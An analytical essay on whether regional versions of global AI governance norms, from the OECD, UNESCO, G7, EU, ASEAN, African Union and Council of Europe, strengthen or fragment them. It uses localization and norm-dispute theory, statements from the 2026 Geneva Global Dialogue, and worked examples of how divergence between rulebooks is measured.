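# Whether Regional Adaptation Strengthens or Fragments Global AI Governance Norms

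## Global AI norms, their regional versions and the two opposing claims

Global AI governance is the set of principles, laws, standards and institutions through which governments try to steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. Much of it rests on a few short documents that many countries share. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, wrote the first in 2019. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, and the G7 group of large advanced economies later wrote their own. The documents' principles are general enough that almost nobody objects to them. AI systems should be safe and fair, people should be able to find out how a system reached a decision about them, and someone should be held responsible when a system causes harm.

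Regional organisations and national governments then rewrite the principles to suit their own laws, politics and needs. Officials and scholars disagree about the effect. Some think a region that has adapted a principle will defend it and eventually comply with it. Others expect the versions to diverge until companies cannot satisfy all of them and regulators cannot compare their findings. Both could be right about different rules, so it makes sense to assess each regional version separately.

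### Norms and localization

A norm is a shared expectation about proper conduct, whether or not it is written into law. For example, the expectation that a bank should explain why its software refused a loan can be part of professional habit, a voluntary guide or a statute. *How Ideas Spread* (2004), by the political scientist Amitav Acharya, distinguishes norms, which are always collective and always concern behaviour, from ideas, which a person can hold privately and never act on. A country's signature on a declaration is therefore weak evidence that the country shares the norm.

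Acharya's article is a common starting point for studying how regions change norms that come from outside. He defines localization as the active reconstruction of foreign ideas by local actors until the ideas fit local beliefs and practices to a significant degree. In debates about AI, this process is usually called regional adaptation. Acharya took the concept from historians of Southeast Asia, who had argued that the region's rulers adopted the parts of Indian religion and statecraft that added to their own authority and left out what might upset the existing order. When Buddhism reached Thailand, worshippers placed Buddhist deities beside the local spirits in their shrines, and the standing of both religions changed.

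Localization usually begins with resistance, because people fear that the foreign norm will undermine what they have. It advances when people with standing at home, whom Acharya calls insider proponents, see that the norm could strengthen local institutions. They graft it onto existing rules and prune the parts that do not fit. New institutions then develop from the mixture, with local influence still clearly visible. For this to work, the existing order must be sound enough to be worth keeping, yet visibly unable to answer some new problem. The insiders must not appear to be serving a foreign power. Pruning must also leave the norm's core intact, meaning the part without which it would be a different norm.

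Acharya examines one success and one failure in the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). In the early 1990s, outsiders proposed a security institution for the Asia-Pacific, based on a European idea of common security. ASEAN's members reworked the idea, set up formal security dialogues among themselves and took a central role in a new body for the wider region. Later in the decade, there was a proposal to loosen ASEAN's rule against members interfering in one another's internal affairs. The rule was part of the group's identity, and the attempt produced only a few weak policy instruments.

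Acharya expects localized change to be voluntary, and so to outlast concessions that states make under pressure. He also writes that the resulting behaviour owes more to the old local order than to the imported norm, which is a reason to doubt that a regional version will deliver what the global text promised. He set out to explain institutional change, meaning new tasks, members and policy instruments at a regional body, not whether states comply with rules they have reworked.

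### The shared texts

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), better known as the OECD AI Principles, was the first intergovernmental standard on AI. It has five principles, covering inclusive growth and well-being, human rights and democratic values, transparency, safety, and accountability, and five recommendations on national policy and international cooperation. It was adopted in May 2019, and a month later the leaders of the G20, which includes China, India and other countries outside the OECD, welcomed a set of principles taken from it. The OECD revised the definition of an AI system in November 2023 and the wider text in May 2024, adding material on disinformation, misuse, and people's ability to override or shut down a system that threatens undue harm. The recommendation is a political commitment that is not legally binding, though the OECD expects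 adherents to do their best to follow it. The OECD counts 47 adherents and reports that the European Union, the Council of Europe, the United States and the United Nations all use its definition of an AI system in their own rules or guidance.

The drafters evidently expected regional versions, since they qualified several of the principles with the words "appropriate to the context". In section 2.3 the OECD Council recommends that governments set outcomes but stay flexible about how to reach them. It also recommends that they cooperate across borders so that their rules work together. The dispute is mostly about whether governments can do both at once.

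UNESCO's then 193 member states adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. It covers the whole life of an AI system, from design to retirement, and reaches far more countries than the OECD text. It also prohibits using AI for mass surveillance or for social scoring, which means rating people by their conduct and treating them accordingly. Inter Press Service's *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021) pointed out that UNESCO's members included countries known for using AI for mass surveillance. The commitment remains voluntary, according to the OECD's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an entry in its database of AI policies. By Acharya's test, the ban on mass surveillance is not a norm in those countries, although they adopted the text.

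In 2023, under Japan's presidency, the G7 launched the Hiroshima Process to address the most advanced AI systems. That October, its leaders endorsed a set of guiding principles for organisations that develop advanced AI and a voluntary code of conduct that turns the principles into actions. Under these documents, developers should look for risks and reduce them before and after release, report publicly on what their systems can and cannot do, share information about incidents, protect their models from theft and help users recognise AI-generated content. Both documents build on the OECD Principles but are written for developers, whereas the OECD Principles are written for governments as well. The OECD now runs a reporting framework in which organisations describe how they apply the code.

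### The regional versions and their legal force

Of the main regional texts, only the EU's AI Act imposes duties that a regulator can enforce.

ASEAN published its Guide on AI Governance and Ethics in 2024 and added a companion guide on generative AI in 2025. Both are voluntary, though descriptions sometimes make them sound stronger. *Pragmatic pluralism* (Turobov, Coyle and Harding, 2025), a Cambridge study of AI policy in regional and international forums, says that ASEAN "mandates" fairness safeguards, but the passage it quotes from the guide only recommends what deployers "should" have in place. Elsewhere, the study more accurately describes ASEAN's approach as one of voluntary standards and notices to users.

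*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, dates the African Union's Continental AI Strategy to July 2024. The strategy is a policy plan for 55 member states and creates no legal duties for them. It emphasises development, and a concept note for the consultations on it called for AI "aligned with the culture and aspirations of the African people". The African Union's earlier Data Policy Framework, from 2022, sets out the idea of data sovereignty, which is that a state should protect and control the data that people generate in its internet infrastructure or send through it. Neither the OECD nor the G7 text contains anything quite like this idea.

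The EU's AI Act, a regulation of June 2024, applies directly in all member states, and its duties take effect in stages. It bans a short list of practices, places heavy duties on AI in sensitive uses such as hiring or credit, and sets separate duties for developers of general-purpose models. The banned practices include social scoring, so a provision that UNESCO's members adopted as a voluntary recommendation is enforceable law in the EU. The Act is also a clear case of grafting, because legislators built its rules for high-risk AI largely on the EU's existing product-safety law. This is why its full title lists amendments to older EU laws on aviation, motor vehicles, marine equipment and railways. For the same reason, calling the Act a regional version of the OECD Principles is slightly inaccurate. The EU adopted the OECD's definition of AI and shares its values, but most of the Act's legal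 mechanisms are the EU's own.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation that is separate from the EU and has 46 member states, opened a treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law for signature in September 2024. It is the first international treaty on AI designed to be legally binding. Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay have also signed it, so it is regional mainly in origin. Albania's signature on 15 June 2026 brought the number of signatories to 21 (Council of Europe, 2026). The treaty's list of parties from mid-2026 shows only one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026, and no date of entry into force. To enter into force, the treaty needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe members. The EU's ratification counts towards the five but not the three, because the EU is not a member.

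The negotiators also left room in the treaty for local versions. Under Article 3, each party must address the risks from private companies' use of AI, but may choose how. Norway has declared that it will apply the treaty's own principles and obligations to private actors. Ukraine will take "other appropriate measures". The EU will meet the obligation through the AI Act. A company working in all three places may one day face three different sets of duties under the same provision, all of them lawful. The two claims disagree about whether such differences strengthen or fragment the shared norm.

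### From local rewriting to compliance

Turobov, Coyle and Harding argue for regional versions. They studied 327 official documents from ASEAN, the African Union, the G20 and the Asia-Pacific forum APEC, and concluded that effective governance does not need identical rules everywhere. They look instead for functional equivalence, meaning that different instruments can achieve the same result. One region may test new systems under supervision while another requires representative training data, and both may end up with less biased AI. They add that imported rules can fail to fit local conditions. ASEAN has 117 million informal workers, and rules written for formal corporations will do little for them.

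If Acharya's account of localization is joined to this argument, the claim becomes a chain with four links.

1. Rewriting produces ownership. Officials and experts who have fought over a text and fitted it to their own institutions come to regard it as theirs. The link is weak where foreign consultants did the drafting or where a region copied the wording whole, and the drafting history will often show which happened.
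2. Ownership produces legitimacy beyond the drafters. Legislators, courts, companies and campaigners accept the norm because people they already trust vouch for it. Good evidence would be the norm turning up in the arguments of people who had no part in writing it, above all those who opposed it at first.
3. Legitimacy produces domestic law. For ASEAN and the African Union this link carries nearly all the weight, since their own texts bind nobody. One looks for statutes, budgets and a regulator with staff.
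4. Domestic law produces compliance, so that companies and public agencies do something they would otherwise not have done.

A chain like this can fail at the fourth link even when the first three hold. For example, a government may sincerely want to audit AI systems but have nobody able to do it. Turobov and colleagues recognise this problem and argue that in these regions building capacity is itself the means of enforcement, with peers helping one another to comply instead of relying on sanctions. That may well be true of some programmes. However, the study's evidence consists of policy documents, which show what governments intend but not whether conduct changed.

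They also apply a looser notion of equivalence to data than to bias. On bias, they argue that four forums use different tools to reach the same outcome. On data, they find that APEC and the G20 promote free flows across borders, while the African Union and ASEAN lean towards local control. They concede that nobody could merge these approaches into one framework, but still call them functionally equivalent because each solves the problem its own members face. But these are different problems, and a company that moves data from Nairobi to Singapore has to deal with both solutions. If equivalence means only that each region's rules suit that region, no divergence could count as fragmentation and no evidence could disprove the claim. The stricter version they apply to bias, in which the results have to match, is the one worth testing.

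### From divergent readings to failed coordination

Fragmentation means that several rules on one subject conflict, or that people cannot meet, compare or enforce them together. Rules that merely differ are not fragmented. Interoperability is the ability of different systems to exchange and use each other's information, such as test results, incident reports or certificates. Compatibility requires only that one actor can obey all the laws at once. For example, if two countries each require a safety test before release, with different methods and pass marks, a developer can run both tests, so the laws are compatible. They are not interoperable if neither regulator can use the other's result.

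António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, is the most prominent person to have warned of fragmentation in AI rules. UN News' *Science-led governance of AI can help power sustainable development* (2026) quotes him as saying at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi on 20 February 2026 that "without a common baseline, fragmentation wins". By fragmentation he meant regions operating under incompatible policies and technical standards, which he said would raise costs, weaken safety and widen divides. He wanted countries to align how they test systems and measure risks. National Herald's *UN chief calls for global interoperability to mitigate AI fragmentation risks* (2026) reported his example of a startup in New Delhi that could then sell worldwide on shared benchmarks. In July, opening the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, he said that a patchwork of incompatible rules "protects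 no one".

The reasoning behind such warnings is that when two governments interpret the same principle differently, their regulators write different duties. In the worst case the duties contradict each other, for example if one regulator orders a developer to keep users' conversations for audit and the other orders it to delete them. Even where the duties are compatible, results stop being comparable, as with the two safety tests above, and regulators cannot tell whether a system that passed in one place is any safer than one that failed in another. Some companies will release products first, or only, where the duties are lightest, and some will keep a product out of a strict market altogether. Governments that want to act together on a dangerous system then have no common measurements and suspect one another of lax regulation.

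Each of these steps leaves evidence. Conflicting duties can be found in the legal texts. Lost comparability shows when one regulator rejects another's test report and orders new tests. Evasion should show in where companies release or withhold products, although they may make the same choices for commercial reasons. Failed coordination is the hardest step to attribute to divergent rules, because governments that distrust each other would struggle to cooperate even with identical laws. Guterres himself said in February that international cooperation is difficult amid strained trust and technological rivalry, so rivalry may cause both the divergence and the failed coordination. His remarks carry the authority of his office and some plausible reasoning, but his July speech, published by the United Nations as *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety,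 Human Rights*, does not estimate what the patchwork costs.

### Positions in between

Hardly anyone holds either claim in its pure form. The day before he warned about fragmentation, Guterres told the same summit that the future of AI "cannot be decided by a handful of countries" (United Nations, *UN Secretary-General's Remarks to the India AI Impact Summit Opening Ceremony*, 2026). The case for regional voices starts from that premise. Turobov, Coyle and Harding want interoperability but deny that it requires everyone to adopt a single regulatory model.

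One middle position is that rules can be coherent without converging. Laws may differ in wording, institutions and penalties as long as regulators can follow one another's reasoning and use one another's results. Section 2.3 of the OECD text suggests this position, as does the Council of Europe negotiators' decision to let each party choose how to treat private companies. The position is attractive but demanding, because someone has to match one rulebook to another and update the match as both change.

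Another view is that divergence is harmful mainly where no common minimum exists. One region can want cultural fit and another detailed paperwork with little harm, provided that all of them rule out the same few dangers. Guterres comes close to this view. His February warning was conditional on the lack of a common baseline, and in July he asked for baselines specifically for frontier systems, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Agreeing on the minimum is difficult because a government that dislikes a duty will naturally call it a local matter.

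*Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal. Time to Embrace It*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, takes a more resigned view. It treats incompatible rules as settled after 2025 and predicts that the companies that learn to navigate them will shape what follows. It covers AI adoption in banks, hospitals, pharmaceutical laboratories and city governments, where local rules have always differed and firms are used to coping. Its argument is weaker for models whose failures would cross national borders.

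Judging a regional version of a norm takes less effort if the questions are taken in a certain order. The first is whether the region has changed how the norm applies or removed its core. If the core is gone, even strong local support counts for little, because people are supporting a different norm. If the core remains, the second question is how far the concrete duties differ from those elsewhere. Answering it means comparing specific requirements, since two texts with the same headings can require very different things. The third question is whether the version has won support and changed conduct, and whether those gains outweigh the problems that divergence causes. Officials may be able to avoid some of those problems by matching the provisions of two frameworks and accepting each other's reports, without rewriting either law. Frontier AI comes last because the least careful country may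 set the level of risk for all the others, so a degree of divergence that is harmless in loan software could be far too much.

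## Telling an adapted norm from a changed one

Acharya allows a region to prune an outside norm as long as the core survives, so anyone judging a regional version has to define that core. The core is best written down before reading the regional text, as a duty that somebody owes to somebody else. "AI should be trustworthy" does not work as a test, because no government would publish a text that contradicts it. "A person harmed by an automated decision can get someone to review and change it" works better, because a regional text could leave it out.

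Removing the parts of a duty one at a time shows which part is its core. Human oversight is a good example. Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, said in Geneva in July 2026 that oversight cannot be a rubber stamp and requires an identified person with the authority, competence, time, independence and power to alter or even stop a system (quoted from a machine transcript, the UN's *Respecting, protecting and promoting human rights*). A region could argue over how much time or training the overseer needs and still have oversight. If the overseer cannot alter anything, they can only sign off on what the system does, and the region no longer has oversight.

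### Disputes over application and over validity

Governments constantly argue about norms, and an argument does not by itself show that a norm is failing. In *Things We Lost in the Fire*, Deitelhoff and Zimmermann (2018) hold that the effect depends on what the argument is about. In a dispute over application, both sides accept that the norm binds them but disagree about whether it covers a particular case or what it requires there. In a dispute over validity, the challenger thinks the norm should not bind at all. Their earlier working paper of the same title makes the same distinction and holds that a prolonged challenge to validity often weakens the norm. Disputes over application can strengthen a norm, since each side has to appeal to it and the argument settles points that the drafters left vague.

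*Things We Lost in the Fire* discusses controversies over the ban on torture and the Responsibility to Protect, among others. Under the Responsibility to Protect, which UN members endorsed in 2005, other states may act through the Security Council when a government fails to protect its people from atrocities. In 2011 the Council authorised force to protect civilians in Libya, and the bombing campaign that followed ended with the fall of the government. Brazil thought the campaign had gone too far, but it disputed how the principle was applied and did not ask to abolish it. It proposed an additional principle, "responsibility while protecting", which would limit the use of force and make those using it report to the Council.

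The torture ban shows that the distinction can be hard to apply. After 2001, lawyers in the US government argued that certain harsh interrogation methods fell short of the legal definition of torture. They did not argue for abolishing the ban, so formally the dispute was about how to apply it, but under such a narrow definition the ban would have forbidden little. Any government that wants to get rid of a popular norm has reason to argue this way, because rejecting it openly is embarrassing. The parties' own words are therefore an unreliable way to classify a dispute, and one has to ask what would be left of the norm if the challenger won.

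Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and colleagues (2023) found in *International Norm Disputes* that norms stay robust when challengers contest their application, as long as the dispute does not become permanent. A government that disputes every application of a norm, year after year, is in effect disputing the norm's validity.

Two objections remain. Some norm researchers deny that a norm has any fixed content apart from the ways people use it, so its "core" would be just the reading that prevails at the moment. This may not matter much for judging a regional version, since we only need to know which reading the region accepted when it signed. The other objection is that governments may dare to attack a norm openly only once it is already weak, which would make the attack a symptom of the weakness rather than its cause.

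The book also looks at why disputes move from a norm's application to its validity. In its present-day cases, they moved because international institutions were seen as procedurally unfair. In its historical cases, the power of the challengers mattered more. On this account, complaints about access to AI talks deserve attention even when they do not touch on any norm. The G77, a bloc of more than 130 developing countries that often speaks together with China at the UN, made one such complaint in its *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026) of 8 April. Ahead of the Geneva meeting, it asked for travel support and for no overlapping sessions, because many of its delegations are small. Linda Bonyo, the Kenyan lawyer who co-chaired the human rights session there, said that an AI worker due to attend had been unable to get a visa.

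### Five grades of change

The scale below runs from changes that leave a norm's core intact to changes that remove it. Each duty should be rated separately, because a regional document can keep some duties whole and remove the core of others.

1. Same duty in new words. The OECD Principles cover accountability and people's ability to override a system. Pakistan's IT minister told the Geneva meeting that her country's AI policy keeps humans "in the loop", "on the loop" and "in command". By this she meant that AI supports human decisions, that oversight is built in, and that legal responsibility stays with people. The vocabulary has changed and the duty has not. (Her speech is in another machine transcript, the UN's *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*.)
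2. Added duty. The EU has added a ban on sexual deepfakes to its AI Act, as the Dutch minister for the digital economy mentioned in Geneva. The OECD Principles contain nothing so specific, but the ban takes nothing away from them.
3. Different means. Both the EU and ASEAN want people to oversee important automated decisions. The EU requires this by law for high-risk systems. Under the ASEAN guide, as Huang and Lee describe it, organisations work out the right level of human involvement through a risk assessment. ASEAN had little choice, since it has no power to pass laws, as Wang, in *ASEAN's Approach to AI Governance*, points out.
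4. Narrowed scope. The AI Act does not apply to systems that governments use only for military, defence or national security purposes. The OECD's principle on human rights has no such exception.
5. Removed core. A text keeps the heading "human oversight" but has an official sign off decisions that she has no power to change. This example is invented. Real ones are hard to find in official documents, since governments seldom announce that they have dropped a principle they signed.

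Narrowed scope is the difficult grade to assign. Nearly every rule has exceptions, and most are harmless. As with the torture memos, the test is how much of the rule remains. Exempting firms with five employees from a rule against biased hiring software would leave most of the rule intact. But exempting the police from a ban on mass surveillance would leave very little of the ban, because the police and security services are the most likely to carry out such surveillance. Such a text belongs in the fifth grade, whatever its drafters call the exemption.

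The grades do not measure how burdensome a change is. An added duty does not change the core of the norm, but it may still be the most expensive change on the list for a company that has to comply.

### Human rights in "human-centred AI"

Most governments say that they want "human-centred", "human-centric" or "people-centred" AI. For some, this includes a commitment to human rights, while others mean only that AI should benefit people. These meanings lead to different conclusions when a benefit to many people conflicts with the interests of one. Software that catches more welfare fraud may be good for the public and still cut off payments to a family that did nothing wrong. The family needs a right it can invoke, because it may lose if the decision depends on overall benefit.

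Tech Global Institute, a policy lab focused on how technology companies and governments treat people outside rich countries, offered a workable statement of the core. Its representative proposed in Geneva that every affected person should have disclosure, contestability and remedy, with "genuine pluralism above that floor". This means people should be able to find out that a system was used on them, challenge the result and get redress. Another advantage of the proposal is that no European government wrote it.

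The text of the OECD Principles meets this standard fairly well, although the principles are not enforceable. Under the second principle, those who build and use AI should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including privacy, equality and labour rights. Under the transparency principle, people harmed by an AI system's output should also be able to challenge it.

The seven principles in ASEAN's guide cover human-centricity, fairness, transparency, privacy, safety, accountability and robustness. Human rights is not a separate principle, though several of the seven protect things that human rights lawyers would recognise as rights. ASEAN's 2012 Human Rights Declaration says that governments must consider the realisation of rights in their regional and national context. The guide does not alter or replace any national law, so whether a person in an ASEAN country can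 contest a decision depends on that country's statutes. According to Wang, many members lacked privacy laws when the guide came out. "Different means" is a fair grade for the guide, but a provisional one, because if national law provides no remedy either, there are no means at all.

The African Union's strategy emphasizes development but also refers to human rights, and nearly all the Union's members are parties to the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, a binding treaty. Development and data sovereignty are therefore best read as additions to human rights commitments. An assessor should reconsider this reading if a government cites either one as a reason to refuse someone a remedy.

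### The statements in Geneva

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, was the first meeting on the subject open to every UN member under a General Assembly mandate. Delegations came from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. Governments read out statements, which makes the meeting unusually useful for comparing wording across regions.

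In *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the legal scholars Yohannes Eneyew Ayalew, José-Miguel Bello y Villarino and Fleur Johns found no reference to human rights, dignity or freedom in the joint statement of the G77 and China. Türkiye, Japan and a group of states promoting AI capacity-building did not mention human rights either. The EU, Australia and Uruguay referred explicitly to human-centric AI grounded in international human rights law. The scholars concluded that the need for a rights-based approach to AI evidently "divides jurisdictions".

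The G77 and EU statements do differ in wording. The G77 called AI "first and foremost, a development issue" and spent most of its July statement on finance, infrastructure, skills and technology transfer. It also described transparency, accountability, human oversight, safeguards against discrimination and respect for international law as essential, but human rights are missing. The written text of the EU's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) puts "individuals, their dignity, rights, freedoms and well-being" at the centre of AI development.

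It is less clear that the silence is a rejection. The G77 made at least five statements for the Dialogue between January and July, four of them at preparatory meetings in New York. In January it wanted AI to be people-centred and to respect international law. In April it supported the co-chairs' proposed list of themes, which included human rights. On 8 May it objected to the use of AI for surveillance and manipulation, and asked countries to analyse risks on the basis of UNESCO's principles. UNESCO's Recommendation puts human rights first among its values. Five days later, at a session on the human rights theme, the G77 used the words itself. It said that countries must develop AI "in line with international law", and closed by hoping for AI that "respects human rights".

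The G77's joint statement did not mention human rights, but several members did when they spoke for themselves. India listed upholding human rights among its foundational principles for AI, and Indonesia's minister wanted human rights, privacy and meaningful human oversight to remain central to AI governance. Uruguay's diplomats delivered both the G77's statement and Uruguay's own, which included human rights. A joint statement contains what more than 130 governments and China could all endorse. An omission may mean that one member objected, or just that the drafters had other priorities, and the text does not show which.

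Japan's silence on human rights is even weaker evidence of a changed norm. Japan has signed the Council of Europe's treaty on AI and human rights, which is a far more serious act than mentioning them in a speech. Türkiye is a member of the Council of Europe and a party to the European Convention on Human Rights. In the transcript, Germany's minister does not mention human rights either, but he began by aligning himself with the EU's statement. The US representative did not mention them and spoke of citizens' "liberty and way of life".

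One reason for concern is that in May, when the topic was human rights, the G77 referred instead to international law in general. Türk told the same Dialogue that human rights law is a binding legal framework, so the two phrases may mean the same thing. But a state is bound mainly by the treaties it has ratified, and China has signed but not ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. "In line with international law" therefore requires less of China than of Uruguay. The group also asks for full respect for national sovereignty and national circumstances, which a government could use to avoid scrutiny. On the scale, this is at worst "narrowed scope". Classifying it as "removed core" would require more evidence, such as a vote against human rights language or a negotiating draft in which the bloc had deleted it.

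The co-chairs of the Dialogue went to the other extreme. The UN's digest of their summary lists respecting, protecting and promoting human rights as one of four areas of "emerging convergence". But the co-chairs were two ambassadors whose job was to find common ground, so their summary is no better evidence of agreement than a missing phrase is of division. Both readings rely on prepared speeches to answer a question about conduct.

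### Ways the classification goes wrong

Diplomatic wording is easily mistaken for practice. In *The Internet Had a North Star* (2026), Konstantinos Komaitis, who writes on internet governance, says that speakers he heard in Geneva repeatedly invoked safety, accountability and human rights but disagreed completely about what governance should achieve. Nighat Dad, founder of Pakistan's Digital Rights Foundation, gave a more concrete example during the human rights session. She said that companies make meaningful human rights assessments where the law compels them, mainly in the EU, and then release the same systems in poorer countries without any equivalent process. Two countries can have the same sentence about human rights in their AI strategies while their residents get quite different protection. A grade should therefore be based on the duties in force, with speeches used at most as hints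 about where to look.

Translation can create apparent differences between norms or hide real ones. Translators render the Chinese phrase *yi ren wei ben* as "people-oriented", "people-centred" or "human-centred", so someone comparing English versions may mistake a change of translator for a shift in doctrine. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security. A rule about testing models for accidents and a rule about protecting the state can both use it, but an English reader sees only the word the translator picked. A speech in English may also differ from its published text. The EU's written statement includes the passage about dignity and freedoms, but the machine transcript of the speech does not, so a count of those two words in the transcript would give the EU the same result as the G77. It is safest to compare the original-language texts and ask a lawyer who can read them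 what a company would have to do.

Some countries are moving in the same direction at different speeds. Indonesia's minister said her government was drafting a presidential regulation on AI ethics, and that platforms had deactivated 5 million accounts under a rule that keeps children under 16 off high-risk services. She ended her speech with the words "capacity before compliance", which could pass for a refusal. Chad's minister admitted that his country had no general framework and described the work on one. Neither country is rejecting the norm. But a government can also refuse a norm by delaying indefinitely, so it is fair to ask for a date, a budget and an office in charge. A government that still has none of these after several years has probably chosen a different direction.

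The hardest mistake to notice is treating one's own region's version of a norm as its core, because the person making it believes they are simply applying the norm. Wolff and Zimmermann (2015) recount in *Between Banyans and battle scenes* that research on liberal norms long pictured them as spreading outward in a line, and that scholars have since turned to how people contest them. Someone who treats the home version as the original and all others as copies is still using the older picture. In May 2026 the EU called international law and human rights online "the common minimum base" for making AI rules compatible. An assessor who starts from there will find that the G77's July statement falls short. One who starts from the G77's view that AI is a development issue will find that the EU's statement falls short, since it contains no promise of finance or technology transfer.

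Swapping the two starting points in this way is a useful check, but it does not mean that each region may define the core for itself. Most G77 countries were among the UNESCO members that adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, with its human rights commitments, so holding them to it does not impose a European idea. Where possible, the core should come from a text that both the assessor's region and the other region adopted.

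Such texts still need interpreting. In *Intervention at the Stakeholder Consultation for the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Lara Castro (2026), speaking for the Latin American organisation Derechos Digitales, cited paragraph 55 of the UN's Global Digital Compact as anchoring AI cooperation in human rights law. Research ICT Africa, a policy institute, cited the same paragraph in Geneva for its commitment to inclusive participation. Assessors should name the clause from which they took the norm's core and explain how they read it, so that someone from the other region can object.

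## Measuring how far regional rules diverge

Grading duties one at a time shows whether a region has kept a norm. A company that sells in two regions, or a regulator who wants to rely on a neighbour's findings, also needs to know how far apart the two sets of rules are overall. To measure this, researchers must choose which texts to compare, what to count in them and which formula to apply. They have made these choices in at least three ways, and the results differ so much that optimists and pessimists about regional adaptation can each cite a credible study.

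### The level of detail

How far rules appear to diverge depends most on what is counted. Fritz and Giardini (2024), in *Governments use different policy areas for each OECD AI Principle*, traced the OECD's principle on human rights and democratic values through national rules. Some governments pursue it mainly through data governance, others through consumer protection. Within data governance, some give people rights over their data while others concentrate on keeping the data secure. Within consumer protection, some let people contest a discriminatory result while others prohibit discriminatory systems. Giardini and Fritz (2024), in *The Anatomy of AI Rules*, compared rules in more detail and found that two governments can impose the same requirement to serve the same principle and still differ in details that hinder interoperability.

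Safety and transparency follow the same pattern. China, the EU and the United States discussed AI safety together in November 2023 and issued the Bletchley Declaration, which Giardini, Jenzer and Pagnacco (2024), in *AI Robustness, Security and Safety*, call a rare display of alignment. Giardini and Fischer (2024), in *AI Transparency and Explainability*, found that governments share two worries: people may not notice they are dealing with a machine, and they cannot see what lies behind its decisions. But governments chose different requirements to address these worries.

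Rules on the same topic can differ in detail, so measured agreement usually falls as the categories used to compare them get narrower. A researcher who wants a high or low figure can often get one by choosing broad or narrow categories.

### Two invented rulebooks

The measured overlap between two rulebooks depends on what the shared requirements are divided by. Suppose one region's rulebook contains 20 requirements, another's contains 15, and seven appear in both. The Jaccard index, the usual measure of overlap, divides the shared requirements by the total number of distinct requirements, which gives 7/(20 + 15 − 7) = 7/28, or 25%. But the larger rulebook covers 7/15 of the smaller one, or 47%, and the smaller covers 7/20 of the larger, or 35%.

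All three figures are correct, but they are useful to different people. A company that complies with the larger rulebook must meet eight new duties to enter the other region, while a company going in the opposite direction must meet 13. The coverage figures are more useful to these companies because overlap is the same in both directions. For the same reason, a diplomat tracking whether two regions' rules are diverging over time may prefer the overlap figure.

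Overlap scores make a difference in length look like divergence. If the larger rulebook contained all 15 of the smaller one's requirements, overlap would still be only 15/20, or 75%, even though a company that complied with the larger would also comply with the smaller. Regional guides are often shorter than statutes, so anyone assessing a guide should calculate coverage too.

Now suppose that the 28 requirements fall under five principles, and that each rulebook has at least one requirement under each. Counting principles gives perfect agreement. Suppose also that only three of the seven shared requirements match exactly, while the other four set different deadlines or bind different companies. If only exact matches count, those four become eight separate requirements, the total rises from 28 to 32, and overlap falls to 3/32.

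| What is counted (invented figures) | Larger rulebook | Smaller rulebook | Shared | Overlap | Share of smaller rulebook covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principles | 5 | 5 | 5 | 100% | 100% |
| Requirements | 20 | 15 | 7 | 25% | 47% |
| Requirements that match in detail | 20 | 15 | 3 | 9% | 20% |

The rules are the same in every row, so a percentage for divergence means little without the unit and formula used to calculate it.

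Every row also gives all requirements equal weight. A duty to tell users they are talking to a chatbot counts as much as a duty to obtain a licence before release. Weighting the requirements, for example by compliance cost, would help, but much of the result would then depend on the weights.

### Themes in the documents of four forums

The Cambridge study by Turobov and colleagues, the main evidence for the optimists, counts themes in 327 documents and press releases from 2015 to 2024: 72 from APEC, 85 from ASEAN, 99 from the African Union and 71 from the G20. A language model labelled passages by theme. The researchers then checked the quotations by hand, developed the themes further and drew a network linking each forum to the themes it mentions most.

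All four forums share ten core themes: digital transformation, the digital economy, transformative AI, gender equality, policy development, education and skills, international cooperation, work and labour, climate and environmental policy, and AI strategy. Another five, including data governance and AI ethics, appear in three of the four.

These are topics, and documents can make very different commitments on the same topic. On gender equality, the study quotes an APEC statement that policy fails if women are not at its centre, an ASEAN pledge to make women and other groups readier to use AI, an African Union promise to reduce bias, and a G20 call for more women and girls to study subjects such as machine learning. A government could act on any one of these while ignoring the rest, and none of them sets out what developers should do.

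The list of ten shared themes also omits safety, transparency and accountability, which are the main subjects of AI rules and each have an OECD principle. The researchers compare the forums on transparency separately, but of the four passages they quote, only ASEAN's is about telling people that a system is in use. In the others, APEC asks policymakers to think carefully about automated decisions, the African Union calls for AI to fit African culture, and the G20 welcomes a set of principles, one of which is transparency. These passages are weak evidence that the four forums are taking different routes to the same result.

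The count of ten shared themes also depends on a cut-off. The network links a forum to a theme once the forum has mentioned it eight times. By the study's own counts, a cut-off of 14 would leave six of the ten themes shared by all four forums. For example, gender equality would drop out because ASEAN mentioned it only 13 times, and AI strategy would drop out because the G20 mentioned it only 13 times. A cut-off of 20 would leave two themes, digital transformation and transformative AI. Both 8 and 14 are defensible choices. Eight mentions is also a higher rate per document in the G20's 71 documents than in the African Union's 99.

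Overlapping membership probably adds to the agreement as well. Nine countries, including China, Japan and the United States, belong to both APEC and the G20. Seven ASEAN members belong to APEC, and the African Union has been a member of the G20 since 2023. The same topics are likely to come up when the same governments negotiate in several forums, so these are not four independent observations.

A document can also mention a policy without taking a position on it. One of the APEC documents, a workshop report, notes that seven Latin American countries had adopted AI strategies or were about to. Turobov and colleagues treat all seven as APEC economies that are developing aligned approaches, but only Chile, Mexico and Peru are members. The researchers checked quotations by hand, which catches passages that the language model put under the wrong theme. It does not find passages that the model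 missed, and it may not catch a passage that fits the theme but describes somebody else's policy.

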